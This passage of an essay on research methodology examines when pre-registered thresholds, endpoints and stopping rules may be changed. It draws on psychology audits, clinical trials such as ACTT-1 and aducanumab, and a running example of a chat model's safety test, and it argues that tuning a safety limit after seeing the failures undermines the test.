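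Revision B has no calculation to correct. Once the team knows that the model failed 14 times, any new limit it picks is fitted to that number, so the same results can't test it. The team could register a limit of 3% and test the model on 500 new requests. If the true failure rate is 2.8%, the model would pass about two times in three. The new test would have a known false-pass rate, but the team would still have to explain why a 3% failure rate is acceptable.

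Scientists have long faced a similar problem when a prediction fails, because they can blame either the theory or an auxiliary assumption needed to test it, such as that the instruments worked or that nothing else interfered. In *Appraising and Amending Theories*, Meehl (1990) argues that it is reasonable to save the theory by changing an auxiliary only if the theory already has "money in the bank", meaning a record of predicting things that would otherwise have been very surprising. Correctly naming the five days in April on which it will rain would add a lot to that record, while correctly predicting only that it will rain that month would add almost nothing. A good amendment also fits the core of the theory and leads to new predictions that pass new tests, and it isn't tailored to the one case that went wrong.

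The claim that the chat model is safe enough also depends on auxiliary assumptions. The grader must read answers correctly, which is disputed in revision A, and the harm budget must have the right inputs. Correcting a typing error doesn't require a record of accurate forecasts, since anyone can compare the calculation with the forecast. Meehl's conditions become useful if the team says that the forecast itself was wrong. The team should then show that its past forecasts were accurate, check the new one against later traffic, and use it in every other limit that depended on the old one.

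Hayes (2004), in *Falsification and the protective belt surrounding entity postulating theories*, objects that Meehl claims to test theories by trying to refute them but really recommends looking for confirmation. The danger is that a developer could use a good record to excuse a bad result on the model it now wants to release.

### Four hard cases

A derivation may have several defensible inputs. The FDA describes six trials of aspirin after a heart attack. Five favoured aspirin, but in the sixth and largest, slightly more patients died on aspirin than on placebo. Combining all six shows no reliable benefit, so there is no usable M1. A simple pooling of the other five puts the risk of death on aspirin at 0.79 times the risk on placebo, with a cautious estimate of 0.91, which would be enough to calculate a margin. The FDA says that excluding the largest trial because of its different result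 would be invalid without a good clinical or scientific reason.

The team would have a similar problem if one department had forecast 20,000 harmful requests and another 30,000, and neither had made a mistake. The harm budget would then support any limit from 2% to 3%, and choosing within that range would be tuning. The team should still check whether the choice changes the verdict. When Anterola and colleagues used the lowest figure in their range for cybercrime, $100 billion, their result for public access was about $13 billion, still above $1 billion. Their verdict on more restricted access did depend on the inputs. The verdict on the chat model also depends on them, because 2.8% lies between 2% and 3%, so the team should keep the limit it registered.

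Someone may also write the derivation after the failure. To adopt revision C, the team needs a document containing the calculation, dated before the test. Without one, it could choose inputs that give 3%, such as 600 and 20,000, 750 and 25,000, or 900 and 30,000. A late derivation is less suspicious when it has no adjustable inputs. Physicists who had registered the wrong limit for S could correct it to 2 at any time, because the theorem doesn't depend on their results.

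In another case, the typing error is real and needs correcting, but the team found it only because the model failed, and there may be other errors. For example, if the cap of 600 harmful answers should have been 400, the correct limit is 400 divided by 20,000, which is 2% again. Before adopting revision C, the team should have someone check every input, preferably someone who doesn't know the result, and agree to accept whatever limit the corrected inputs give.

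Finally, the team may have forgotten about sampling noise. It multiplied 2% by 500 to get a limit of 10 failures, but a model with a true failure rate of exactly 2% will fail more than 10 times in about 42% of tests. Whether correcting for this justifies a higher limit depends on what the team wanted the test to guarantee.

| Guarantee | Failures allowed | Model with 14 failures |
|---|---|---|
| A 2% model passes at least 80% of the time | 13 | Blocked |
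| A 2% model passes at least 90% of the time | 14 | Passes |
| A 2% model passes at least 95% of the time | 15 | Passes |
| A 2% model passes at most 5% of the time | 4 | Blocked |

The limits in the first three rows reduce the developer's risk of failing through bad luck, while the limit in the last row reduces the public's risk from a lucky pass. Drug trials use the last row's approach, since they must show that a new drug's shortfall is smaller than the margin even after allowing for noise. At the FDA's usual error rate of 2.5%, the team could allow only 3 failures. The team could have calculated any of these limits before the test, but it didn't register which guarantee it wanted. If it now picks the second or third row, it is tuning the limit to 14 failures, just as revision B does.

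## When may psychologists depart from a preregistration, and how often do they say so?

Psychologists depart from registered plans in many ways besides changing a threshold, such as when they lose participants, find typing errors in their plans, or discover that their data don't suit the test they chose. In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), Daniel Lakens, who defends pre-registration on grounds of severity, describes five occasions for departing: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, violations of untested assumptions, and the falsification of auxiliary hypotheses. He wants researchers to consider how each deviation affects the severity of the test and the validity of the inference, meaning roughly whether the analysis still supports their conclusion. A deviation can improve validity while reducing severity, or the reverse.

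### Five reasons to deviate

Unforeseen events are often trivial. In *Loss avoidance during social interactions*, the researchers realised that one participant in their second experiment had already taken part in the first. They excluded that person, although their plan had no rule about repeat participants, and added such a rule to the plan for the third experiment. The exclusion made the inference more valid, because someone who has seen the task before may respond differently. It probably reduced the test's severity very little, since a team can spot a repeat participant without looking at that person's answers.

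Other exclusions depend on participants' answers. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, quote a team that removed four people for reporting outcomes above 6 in more than half of their trials, which showed that they hadn't followed the instructions. Exclusions like this could let a team remove the people whose answers weaken its result. To address this, the team reported that its findings were the same with the four included.

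Errors in a plan can be easy to prove. The plan for *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, a large trial in men, correctly stated in words which way the researchers expected risk aversion to move. But for some secondary analyses it gave the predicted signs of the regression coefficients backwards, because the researchers had assumed that a higher value of the parameter meant more risk aversion, when it means less. Correcting the signs made the inference valid. It also left the test as severe as before, because the definition of the parameter determines which signs are right. If the researchers had been free to pick whichever signs matched their data, a result in either direction would have confirmed the prediction.

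The same plan didn't specify whether the t-tests would assume equal variances in the two groups, and the researchers assumed that they were equal. Filling this gap doesn't contradict the plan, but anyone who fills it after seeing the data can choose between two p-values, which lowers the test's severity. Reporting both versions would show readers whether the choice mattered. The test's validity depends on whether the chosen version suits the data.

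Lakens gives the example of switching from Student's t-test to Welch's when the variances turn out to be unequal, which violates an assumption of Student's test. Rubin uses the same example against him. Suppose one group has 100 people and the other has 25, and the standard deviation is twice as large in the smaller group. If there is no real difference between the group means, Student's test with a threshold of 0.05 will give a false positive about 18% of the time. Switching to Welch's test brings this close to 5%, so the deviation makes the test more severe and the inference more valid.

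If the larger group has the larger standard deviation, Student's test falsely finds an effect less than 1% of the time. Switching tests in this case makes a significant result easier to get, so the test becomes less severe, but its error rate is still about the 5% the researchers registered. In either case, researchers who refused to switch would report an error rate that their test doesn't have. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* warns that a strict reading of pre-registration can lock researchers into a faulty plan.

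Auxiliary hypotheses cause the most trouble. A psychologist who shows people a sad film to test whether sadness impairs memory assumes that the film makes them sad. If a mood questionnaire shows that it didn't, their memory scores can't count against the theory, and it would be more valid to call the experiment uninformative. But a researcher who blames an auxiliary hypothesis after every failed prediction never severely tests the theory. *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices* argues that researchers should be able to include these assumptions in the registered plan. If the psychologist had registered the questionnaire and the score needed to show that the film worked, nobody could suspect that the memory results had influenced the judgment about whether it did.

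### Which of the five can move a threshold?

Lakens's categories cover all kinds of deviation, but few of them give a reason to change the threshold that decides the result. An unforeseen event affects the data but not the threshold. If a server crash had destroyed 20 of the chat model's 500 answers, the team would apply the same 2% to the remaining 480 and allow up to 9 failures. Missing information can't justify a change either, because that category applies to the threshold only if nobody registered a number.

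An error can justify a new threshold if the threshold came from a calculation, as in revision C, the mistyped forecast.

A violated assumption can also justify a new threshold, though often not the looser one a blocked team wants. Suppose another team tests its model on 500 requests that are really 100, each worded five ways, and the model always treats the five versions alike. The team set its limit of 10 failures assuming 500 independent requests, in which case a model with a true failure rate of 4% would pass about 1 time in 100. With only 100 independent requests, it would pass about 23 times in 100. To bring that back near 1 in 100, the team would have to allow no failures.

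A falsified auxiliary hypothesis can justify changing a threshold only if the threshold was derived from it, as the limit for visible redness was derived from what the naked eye can detect. Revision A concerns the assumption that the grader marks answers correctly, and the 2% limit wasn't derived from that. If the assumption is false, the number of failures changes but the limit stays the same. The team would also have to re-read the 486 answers that the grader marked as refusals, because a grader that misjudged 5 of the 14 failures may also have marked some failures as refusals. Two such errors would raise the corrected count from 9 to 11, and the model would still be blocked.

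Revision B fits none of the five, because the team has learned nothing about the 2% since registering it. In *Best Laid Plans* (2024), a guide to reporting deviations, the psychologists Emily Willroth and Olivia Atherton give changing the significance threshold, or switching from a two-sided to a one-sided test, as their example of an arbitrary deviation to avoid. Revision D doesn't fill a gap in the preregistration, because although the team never defined an ambiguous request, it did register the 500 requests it would use.

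### What a deviation report contains

Willroth and Atherton designed a table with one row for each deviation. Researchers quote the original plan, describe what they did instead, and classify the type of change and the reason for it. They also record whether the deviation came before data collection, during it, after it but before anyone had access to the data, after access but before the planned analysis gave a result, or after that result was known. They then explain how the deviation may affect a reader's view of the findings. A separate part of the table covers steps that the plan left unspecified.

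One row in their worked example comes from their own research. They had planned to subtract 26 from each participant's age and divide by 10, but skipped the division. They made this change after they had access to the data but before they knew the results. It changed only the units of the coefficients, so it had little effect on readers. The same table would be much less favorable to revisions B and C.

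| | Revision B | Revision C |
|---|---|---|
| Registered rule | At most 2% failures | At most 2% failures |
| New rule | At most 3% | At most 3% |
| Reason | 2% was only a round number | Mistyped forecast |
| Timing | After the result was known | After the result was known |
| Effect on the result | Turns a block into a pass | Turns a block into a pass |

The two columns differ only in the reason given, and a reader can't tell from the table whether that reason is true. The team could attach the original forecast for revision C, but it has nothing comparable for revision B.

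Willroth and Atherton also oppose updating a registration once the results are known. They say researchers should leave the plan as it was and report the change as a deviation in the article. The repository PsychArchives similarly lets researchers add a new version of the plan before they have access to the data, and report deviations when they submit the manuscript. Where possible, Willroth and Atherton want researchers to print the results of the registered analysis next to those of the new one. A team that adopted revision C would therefore publish both verdicts, a fail at 2% and a pass at 3%.

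### How often researchers deviate and disclose it

Claesen and colleagues examined every article that the journal *Psychological Science* published with a pre-registration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. The 23 articles had 38 registered plans. They excluded 11 plans, 4 because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan and 7 because the plan lacked some basic detail, most often the statistical analysis. Of the remaining 27 studies, 25 deviated from their plans. Of those 25, 1 disclosed all its deviations, 15 disclosed some, and 9 didn't fully disclose any.

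| Part of the plan | No deviation | All disclosed | Not all disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Exclusion criteria | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Statistical analysis | 9 | 5 | 13 |

Researchers were most open about departures from their planned sample size, which were often tiny. One team explained that it had tested 81 children instead of 80 because it had recruited one by mistake. Researchers were less open about changes to exclusions and analyses, which offer more ways to turn a nonsignificant result into a significant one.

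Researchers who left deviations unreported weren't necessarily hiding them. When Claesen and colleagues wrote to them, some said that reviewers had asked for the changes, and others that the plan contained typing errors or that the details were too minor to mention. Several regarded removing duplicate internet addresses as standard practice that needed no report. Claesen and colleagues treated all deviations as equal and gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt, so a vague plan could score better than a precise one. They had not pre-registered their audit, and disclosed that they had cut their checklist from eight items to six because they had interpreted two inconsistently.

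These were some of the first pre-registered studies in psychology, and the auditors expected practice to improve. They cited a review of 20 gambling studies registered between 2017 and 2020, in which later studies followed their plans more closely, although 65% of the sample had undisclosed deviations. But in a much larger audit, *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024) compared 300 studies with their plans and found that consistency did not differ over time. Undisclosed deviations were frequent, mainly in data collection, statistical models and exclusion criteria. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don’t Go According to Plan* describes an earlier study led by van den Akker, which covered 459 pre-registered studies and found that more than half of the articles had dropped or added hypotheses.

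*A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* (Poole, Linden and colleagues, 2024) applied Claesen's method to a sample of papers published up to 2022. Only 14 papers had plans detailed enough for a full comparison. Ten of them had at least one undisclosed deviation, and the other 4 either followed the plan or disclosed every change. The sample is small and the raters agreed only moderately, so the exact rate means little, but it does not suggest that undisclosed deviations have stopped. Poole and colleagues also reported departing from their own preregistration. Most of the intervention studies they first sampled had plans with too little detail to assess, so they left such studies out when they drew more papers.

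They also scored how precisely each plan fixed the researchers' choices, from 0 for a choice left unspecified to 3 for one fixed completely. The criteria for drawing a conclusion from a test, which include the significance threshold, averaged less than 1. If a plan doesn't state the threshold, readers can't tell whether the researcher changed it later.

Journal editors seem to know how common deviations are. Willroth and Atherton surveyed 34 of them, who guessed on average that 82% of pre-registered studies deviate and 55% report at least one deviation. The editors said disclosed deviations would hardly change their opinion of a manuscript, but undisclosed ones found in review would badly damage it. However, they checked manuscripts against the registered plans only about 65% of the time, and 35% said their journals had no formal procedure for doing so. An undisclosed deviation therefore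 has a fair chance of going unnoticed.

### A retraction over pre-registration

*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) describes a six-year project in which four laboratories discovered 16 new effects and repeated each other's experiments, using large samples and pre-registration. The paper reported that 86% of the replications succeeded, compared with about half in earlier projects. One of the researchers called the work "an existence proof" in an announcement by UC Santa Barbara.

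Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer challenged the paper in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* (cited in FORRT's *False Preregistration*). The journal, *Nature Human Behaviour*, then investigated for more than seven months (Jessica, 2024, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*) and retracted the paper in September 2024. According to the retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the authors had misstated the hypotheses that the overall project was designed to test, and had not pre-registered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, though the article said they had. The editors also objected to "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data" and to incomplete reporting.

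All the authors agreed to the retraction because they had wrongly described the whole project as pre-registered. They disputed the journal's other concerns.

Registered plans for individual experiments could not protect the claim about all 16. Replicability can reasonably be measured in several ways, such as by the share of replications that reach significance or the size of the new effects relative to the old ones, and a researcher who has seen the data can pick the most flattering measure. A developer could make the same mistake by registering a limit for each of a dozen safety tests and deciding only after running them how many the model has to pass.

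Devezer was not demanding that researchers stick rigidly to registered plans. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, which Devezer co-wrote, denies that statistical rigour depends on pre-registration. With an honest label, readers could have treated the high success rate as an exploratory finding.

### The rules at *Psychological Science*

The journal whose pre-registration badges Claesen and colleagues audited no longer awards them. It had given out 296 by the end of 2022, and an article could earn one no matter how vague its plan was. Under the editor Simine Vazire, authors must state which parts of each study they pre-registered, such as the hypotheses or the design, and whether they deviated from the plan. The editors strongly encourage authors to include Willroth and Atherton's table but do not require it, according to the Association for Psychological Science, which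 publishes the journal.

Reviewers and editors then judge how much each deviation or unregistered choice raises the risk of bias, and whether the authors' conclusions account for that risk. Vazire accepts that deviating is sometimes much better than following the plan. The journal applies the same scrutiny to studies without a registered plan, because otherwise researchers could avoid it by not registering one.

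The rules don't list forbidden changes, so a psychologist who raised a significance threshold after seeing the result could disclose the change and still submit the paper. The reviewers would then decide how much of the claim still held.

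## When may a clinical trial change its endpoint, margin or stopping rule?

A psychologist who departs from a plan has to persuade reviewers that the new analysis is sound. Clinical researchers can use a simpler test, which is whether the people changing the plan know how the treatment groups compare. If they don't, they can favour the drug only by luck. Most large drug trials can use this test because they assign patients to treatments at random and hide who got which. *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed* (Evans, 2007) makes this knowledge the main consideration for changing an endpoint, the outcome measure by which a trial judges a treatment.

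The test concerns what people know about the data, so a late change can pass it. The Post-CABG trial, which compared two ways of lowering blood fats after heart bypass surgery, began without a primary endpoint. The investigators planned to compare scans of each patient's arteries at entry and five years later. No second scans would exist until then, so they used the time to choose the endpoint. Evans doesn't generally recommend this but accepts that the choice was independent of the data.

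In *Changes to aspects of ongoing randomised controlled trials with fixed designs*, Coskinas, Simes and colleagues (2020) measured how much such knowledge matters. They used data from a real statin trial in 9,014 heart patients to simulate 100,000 trials in which the drug had no effect. Combining three endpoints, three rules about which patients to include and eight sets of statistical adjustments gave 72 reasonable ways to analyse each trial. The false-pass rate stayed at 5% when the simulated researcher switched analyses at random half the time, but rose to 23% when the researcher chose the analysis with the smallest p-value.

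In other simulations, where the drug did work, choosing the most favourable analysis made a risk reduction of about 12% look like 18%. Random switching again caused no bias. A random change could still be unwise, so Coskinas and colleagues also require that the revised trial address an important question, remain ethical and have enough patients to answer it.

### What pooled data reveal

Researchers often want to change a plan because of data from their own trial. The FIELD trial gave 9,795 people with type 2 diabetes either fenofibrate, which alters blood fats, or a placebo. Its primary endpoint was originally death from coronary heart disease. Partway through, a review of both groups combined showed too few such deaths for the trial to detect a realistic benefit, so the trial changed its endpoint to any coronary event. The reviewers knew how many patients had died but not how many of those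 had taken fenofibrate. Coskinas and colleagues describe this case but did not simulate changes prompted by a trial's own data.

Evans warns that even pooled figures can reveal something about the treatment effect. If 95% of all the patients in two equal groups recover, neither group can have a recovery rate below 90%, so the two rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. A sponsor who had hoped for a 20-point difference would know that the trial was failing.

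Sometimes the stated reason for a change shows that it was informed by the trial's results. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* describes a leukaemia trial that compared fludarabine with chlorambucil and changed its endpoint from complete remission to the time until the disease progressed. The stated reason was that patients on chlorambucil had a lower response rate than expected, which could only be known by seeing the results for that group.

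Evans recommends that researchers ask where the new information came from, whether anyone has reviewed the trial's data, and who is making the decision. The chat model's team does badly on these questions. Its test has no comparison group, so the count of 14 failures is the whole result, and anyone who knows it can tell which way a higher limit would move the verdict. Revision B is based only on that count. Revision C, which concerns the mistyped forecast, is based on an older document, but the people proposing it know the result.

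If a large trial's own results suggest a better endpoint, Evans allows the trial to adopt it, provided it is tested only on data collected afterwards.

### Who may know what?

A data monitoring committee watches for harm while a trial is running. Its members are experts who can see results by treatment group and recommend stopping the trial. Evans thinks this knowledge may make the committee the wrong body to choose a new endpoint. Sponsors and investigators may be unsuitable too, even if they have seen no analysis, because a doctor may notice that certain patients are improving and guess what they are taking. Evans suggests asking an outside panel that has seen none of the trial's data. When the regulator later reviews the results, it has to decide whether an earlier change was independent of them.

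An announced change can also affect the rest of the trial. Doctors and patients may take it as a sign that the treatment isn't working, and some may then leave or decline to join.

The 2012 protocol of the ISCHEMIA trial, a seven-year study of heart disease, allowed an outside panel to extend the trial or change the primary endpoint if the pooled rate of events was too low. In January 2018, 11 months before the trial was expected to end, resuscitated cardiac arrest and hospital admission for unstable angina or heart failure were added to the original endpoint of cardiovascular death or nonfatal heart attack. The full protocol appeared on the public register only the following month. *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* objects that a longer trial would have preserved the original question. The independence test can't settle that objection, because a panel that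 knows nothing about the results can still replace a serious outcome with a less serious one.

Evans cites ICH E9, the 1998 international guideline on the statistics of drug trials, for the principle that researchers must set their endpoints in advance and precisely define the primary endpoint and the method of analysis. In a 24-week trial, a vague endpoint such as "CD4 count", a measure of immune cells, could mean the count at week 24, the change since the start, a doubling, or a rise of at least 50 cells. A researcher could try all four and report the most favorable result without amending the endpoint.

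*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the current standard for reporting randomised trials, requires authors to report and give reasons for important changes made after a trial began, including any outcomes or analyses they had not specified in advance. Evans also wants them to update the public register and state who made the decision and whether those people had seen unblinded data. Without such a record, a proper change can look like cheating. Critics of a trial of the diabetes drug pioglitazone suspected its investigators of inventing a combined endpoint, because an earlier article on the trial's design had not listed it. The investigators replied that they had added it to a revised analysis plan before unblinding the data.

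### Changing the number itself

The same test applies when researchers change a number instead of an outcome. CONSORT 2025 gives the example of an eczema trial originally designed to detect a 3-point difference on a symptom questionnaire, the smallest change thought to matter to patients. That figure came from people with moderate or severe eczema treated by specialists. New evidence put the figure between 2.1 and 2.9, so the researchers lowered their target to 2.5 and raised the planned sample from 200 to 303. The new number came from patients outside the trial, and using it meant more work for the researchers. A non-inferiority margin could change on similar grounds if new trials gave a better estimate of the standard drug's benefit.

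The CAPRICORN trial changed its significance threshold. It tested carvedilol, a beta-blocker, in patients whose hearts had been weakened by a heart attack, and its primary endpoint was death from any cause. During a masked analysis, the monitoring committee noticed that fewer patients were dying than expected, so the trial would probably be too small. The steering committee therefore added a second primary endpoint, death or hospital admission for a cardiovascular problem. To keep the overall false-pass rate at 5%, it split the 0.05 threshold, giving 0.045 to the new endpoint and leaving 0.005 for death alone.

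When the trial reported in 2001, 12% of the patients on carvedilol had died, compared with 15% on placebo, with a p-value of 0.03. That would have met the original threshold of 0.05, but it missed the new one, and carvedilol also missed the combined endpoint. Nobody who knew the results and wanted the drug to succeed would have made this change. The sponsor was still bound by the new threshold, because going back to 0.05 after seeing the deaths would have been a second change, made knowing how it would affect the result.

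### Remdesivir: a new outcome after 72 patients

ACTT-1, a US government trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir, began enrolling hospital patients with Covid-19 on 21 February 2020. Its primary outcome was each patient's condition on day 15, rated on a scale. According to the registry history in *Efficacy and harms of remdesivir for the treatment of COVID-19*, the scale had seven categories at first and eight from 20 March. The eight categories ranged from at home without limitations to dead.

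On 22 March, when 72 patients had enrolled, the trial's statisticians proposed measuring the time to recovery over 28 days instead, according to the trial's preliminary report (Beigel 2020). They didn't know who was receiving remdesivir and had seen no outcome data. Evidence from outside the trial suggested that Covid-19 could last longer than doctors had thought, which made day 15 a poor time for a single measurement. The team finalised the amendment on 2 April, and the monitoring committee did not review results until 27 April.

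When officials announced that remdesivir had worked, a change to the trial's outcome drew suspicion. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Fauci’s announcement of remdesivir trial findings leaves out crucial detail* (2020) urged reporters to ask whether the original outcome had failed to reach significance. The question was reasonable because a registry entry shows when an outcome was changed, but not what the people who changed it knew at the time.

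The preliminary report, published on 22 May, found that patients on remdesivir took a median of 11 days to recover, compared with 15 on placebo. The trial had kept the old primary outcome as its main secondary one, and remdesivir succeeded on that too, with 1.5 times the odds of being in a better category on day 15 (p = 0.001). The final report, *Remdesivir for the Treatment of Covid-19* by Beigel, Tomashek and colleagues, found the same odds ratio.

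Remdesivir also succeeded on the old outcome, so the trial's success did not depend on the change. The change would have been just as legitimate if remdesivir had failed on the old outcome, because its legitimacy depended on what the statisticians knew in March. Publishing both results mainly helps readers who doubt the account of who knew what.

An independent change can still raise the false-pass rate if the monitoring committee has already tested the old outcome. Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues (2025), in *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint*, consider trials that may stop early when the old outcome looks good. If the two outcomes are related, the new one will also tend to look better than it should at that point. Researchers can correct for this with a stricter threshold. ACTT-1 avoided this problem because it had no interim analysis before the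 change.

### Aducanumab: success after a futility stop

Biogen's drug aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. From 2015 the company tested it in two identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with 3,285 patients in total. The primary outcome was the sum of ratings of memory, judgement and four other areas of daily functioning, with a higher score meaning greater impairment.

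Biogen had registered a futility rule, which stops a trial early if the data so far suggest it will fail. *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer’s Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis* notes that the futility analysis pooled data from Biogen's two trials. Pooling made sense only if the drug was working about equally well in each. In March 2019 the analysis predicted failure, and Biogen stopped both trials.

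Three more months of data had come in since the cutoff for that analysis. Six months after the stop, Biogen announced that EMERGE had succeeded. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* reports that EMERGE patients worsened by 1.35 points on the high dose and 1.74 on placebo, a difference of 22% (p = 0.012). In ENGAGE, the high-dose and placebo groups differed by only 0.03 points, and the low dose did slightly better than the high dose.

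Analysing EMERGE after the futility stop did not in itself make a false success more likely. Statisticians often calculate a trial's false-positive rate assuming its futility rule will be ignored, as Yarahmadi and colleagues do, so that a sponsor can continue past the rule without raising that rate. EMERGE also kept its registered outcome and threshold. The greater problem was that Biogen had two trials and relied on the one that worked. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in any one trial, it will pass about 1 time in 1,600 when it must succeed in two independent trials, but about 1 time in 20 when success in either is enough.

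Biogen therefore needed a reason to discount ENGAGE. In 2017 it had raised the high dose for carriers of a gene that increases the risk of Alzheimer's. ENGAGE had started a month before EMERGE, and its high-dose patients received less of the drug overall. According to *Evaluation of cognitive, functional, and behavioral effects observed in EMERGE*, their average total was 109.1 mg per kilogram, compared with 118.3 in EMERGE, and fewer of them ended up free of detectable amyloid (31% against 48%). This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the trial had failed. In *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong* (2022), the biostatistician Scott Emerson warns against analyses of this kind, which sort patients by what happened to them after randomisation. Patients who receive the full dose may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their decline.

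The FDA's clinical review called the effect in EMERGE "robust", but its statistical review raised several objections. *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer’s disease space* (Dickson, Hennessey and colleagues, 2023) examines these objections and mostly rejects them. One was that EMERGE might have succeeded because its placebo group declined unusually fast. If that group had worsened by only 1.56 points, as in ENGAGE, the apparent benefit would have fallen from 0.39 to 0.21. Dickson and colleagues reply that both placebo groups declined by less than the 2 points the planners had expected, and that the low-dose results were similar in the two trials.

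The statistical review also did not count EMERGE's secondary outcomes, because the low dose had missed the primary one (p = 0.09). Dickson and colleagues point out that the plan Biogen had agreed with the FDA allowed testing of the high dose to continue regardless. A registered plan can settle a dispute like this, but Biogen's plan did not specify how to weigh a successful trial against an identical one that failed.

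In November 2020 the FDA put that question to an advisory committee. Ten members voted against treating EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug worked, and one was uncertain. RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* reports that members also complained about a combined briefing document that made it hard to tell the FDA's views from Biogen's.

The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, on different grounds. Dunn (2021), in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*, explained to the committee's chair that the conflicting trials had left doubt about whether patients benefited, but that aducanumab clearly reduced amyloid, which the FDA considered "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". US law already allowed accelerated approval on such indirect evidence, provided the company then ran another trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA and Biogen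 had discussed this route earlier in the drug's development, but the committee had not directly considered it. The FDA therefore used an existing standard, but it chose the easier of two after the committee had been unconvinced that the drug met the harder one.

FDA reviewers also cited results from two other antibodies against amyloid, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*. Evans prefers this kind of evidence, which comes from other trials, but the reviewers already knew aducanumab's results when they used it. One of the antibodies, lecanemab, later slowed decline by 27% in its own trial. That result strengthens the case that removing amyloid helps patients, but it does little to explain why ENGAGE failed.

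The FDA had been stricter with aspirin in the 1980s. The monitoring committee of the Physicians' Health Study recommended stopping the trial because aspirin seemed unlikely to reduce deaths overall, the trial's primary endpoint. By then there was evidence that aspirin prevented heart attacks, but Evans reports that the FDA declined to approve it for that use because preventing heart attacks was not the registered primary endpoint.

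Three members of the advisory committee resigned over aducanumab's approval, and Europe's drug regulator recommended against the drug. Biogen halved its price of $56,000 a year, and Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, agreed to pay only for patients in randomised trials. An internal FDA review judged the agency's contacts with Biogen before the advisory committee meeting appropriate but atypical in three respects (House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, 2022). Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 and ended ENVISION, the trial of about 1,500 patients meant to confirm a benefit. *Second-generation anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's disease* records the trial's termination. ENVISION therefore never provided the new test that the explanation for ENGAGE's failure needed.

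### Undeclared switches

Readers could argue about ACTT-1 and aducanumab because the changes were public, but many such changes are not. Evans cites two comparisons of published trials with their original protocols. Researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary endpoint in 62% of 102 Danish trials and 40% of 48 Canadian trials.

Registers make such checks easier, but a count of edits can mislead. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Ramagopalan, Skingsley and colleagues, 2015) examined 13,238 completed trials with posted results. Trials whose registered primary outcome changed after completion had 1.53 times the odds of reporting a significant result. But about 95% of all the trials had changed that entry at some point, and many of the edits may have been minor wording corrections. The study also didn't check whether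 the changed outcome was the significant one.

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial published over several months in five leading medical journals, all of which had endorsed the CONSORT rules. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to send the journal a correction letter. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that, in total, the articles left out 354 registered outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so. These totals mix primary and secondary outcomes, so they don't show how often a switch made a failed trial look successful.

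The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters, and some editors misunderstood rules their own journals had endorsed. In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues analysed the replies from trial authors. Some argued that readers should trust them, and others criticised the COMPare team personally. Several said it was acceptable to specify outcomes after a trial had begun. That may be true if nobody choosing the outcomes had seen results by treatment group. But CONSORT still required them to declare the change, and readers who don't know that an outcome changed can't ask who changed it or what they knew.

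## Which changes can be made mid-study without raising the error rate?

In drug trials, a late change is judged by whether the people making it know how the treatment groups compare. This rule excludes anyone who has seen the results, but people often learn from early data that a study needs changing. Statisticians and physicists have found ways to make such changes while keeping the false-pass rate at its registered level, or at least letting readers calculate it. Each requires either preparation before the test or data that nobody has seen. The team whose chat model failed on 14 of 500 requests has seen all its data and prepared nothing, so it has few options.

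### Branches written in advance

Researchers can register a change before they need it, as a rule of the form "if X happens, we will do Y". Vaccaro allows this for experiments on AI agents and calls it staged preregistration. In one example, researchers run a pilot study before the main experiment. If the agents get fewer than 20% of the answers right, the researchers lengthen the context by 500 tokens. If the agents get more than 90% right, they take harder questions from a backup set.

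A registered branch lets anyone look up what the researchers would have done with different data, which Gelman and Loken say is usually unknown. Xun relied on such a branch when switching designs. The main test keeps its usual error rate if researchers leave the pilot answers out of the final analysis. If they include those answers, they have to calculate the error rate for the whole procedure, including the branch.

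A branch can be loose even if it is registered in advance. If the chat model's team had registered that it would raise the limit to 15 after 11 to 15 failures, its test would have been as loose as under revision B. A better branch collects more evidence. For example, the team could have registered that 11 to 15 failures would lead to one retest on another 500 requests, and that the model would pass if it failed at most 20 of the combined 1,000. The chance of passing would then be as follows.

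| True failure rate | Limit of 10 | Limit of 10, with the retest | Limit of 15 (revision B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 58% | 69% | 95% |
| 3% | 11% | 12% | 57% |
| 4% | 1% | 1% | 15% |

The retest helps a model with a 2% failure rate that had bad luck, but it barely helps one with a 3% failure rate. After 14 failures, a model can fail at most 6 of the next 500 requests and still pass, which happens only 13% of the time with a 2% failure rate.

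If the team ran this retest now, the figures in the table would still hold, provided that the team would have retested after any result from 11 to 15 and would have stopped after one retest. A pre-registered plan for the retest would have shown both. Without one, readers have to rely on what the team says after a failure.

### MiniBooNE's energy limit

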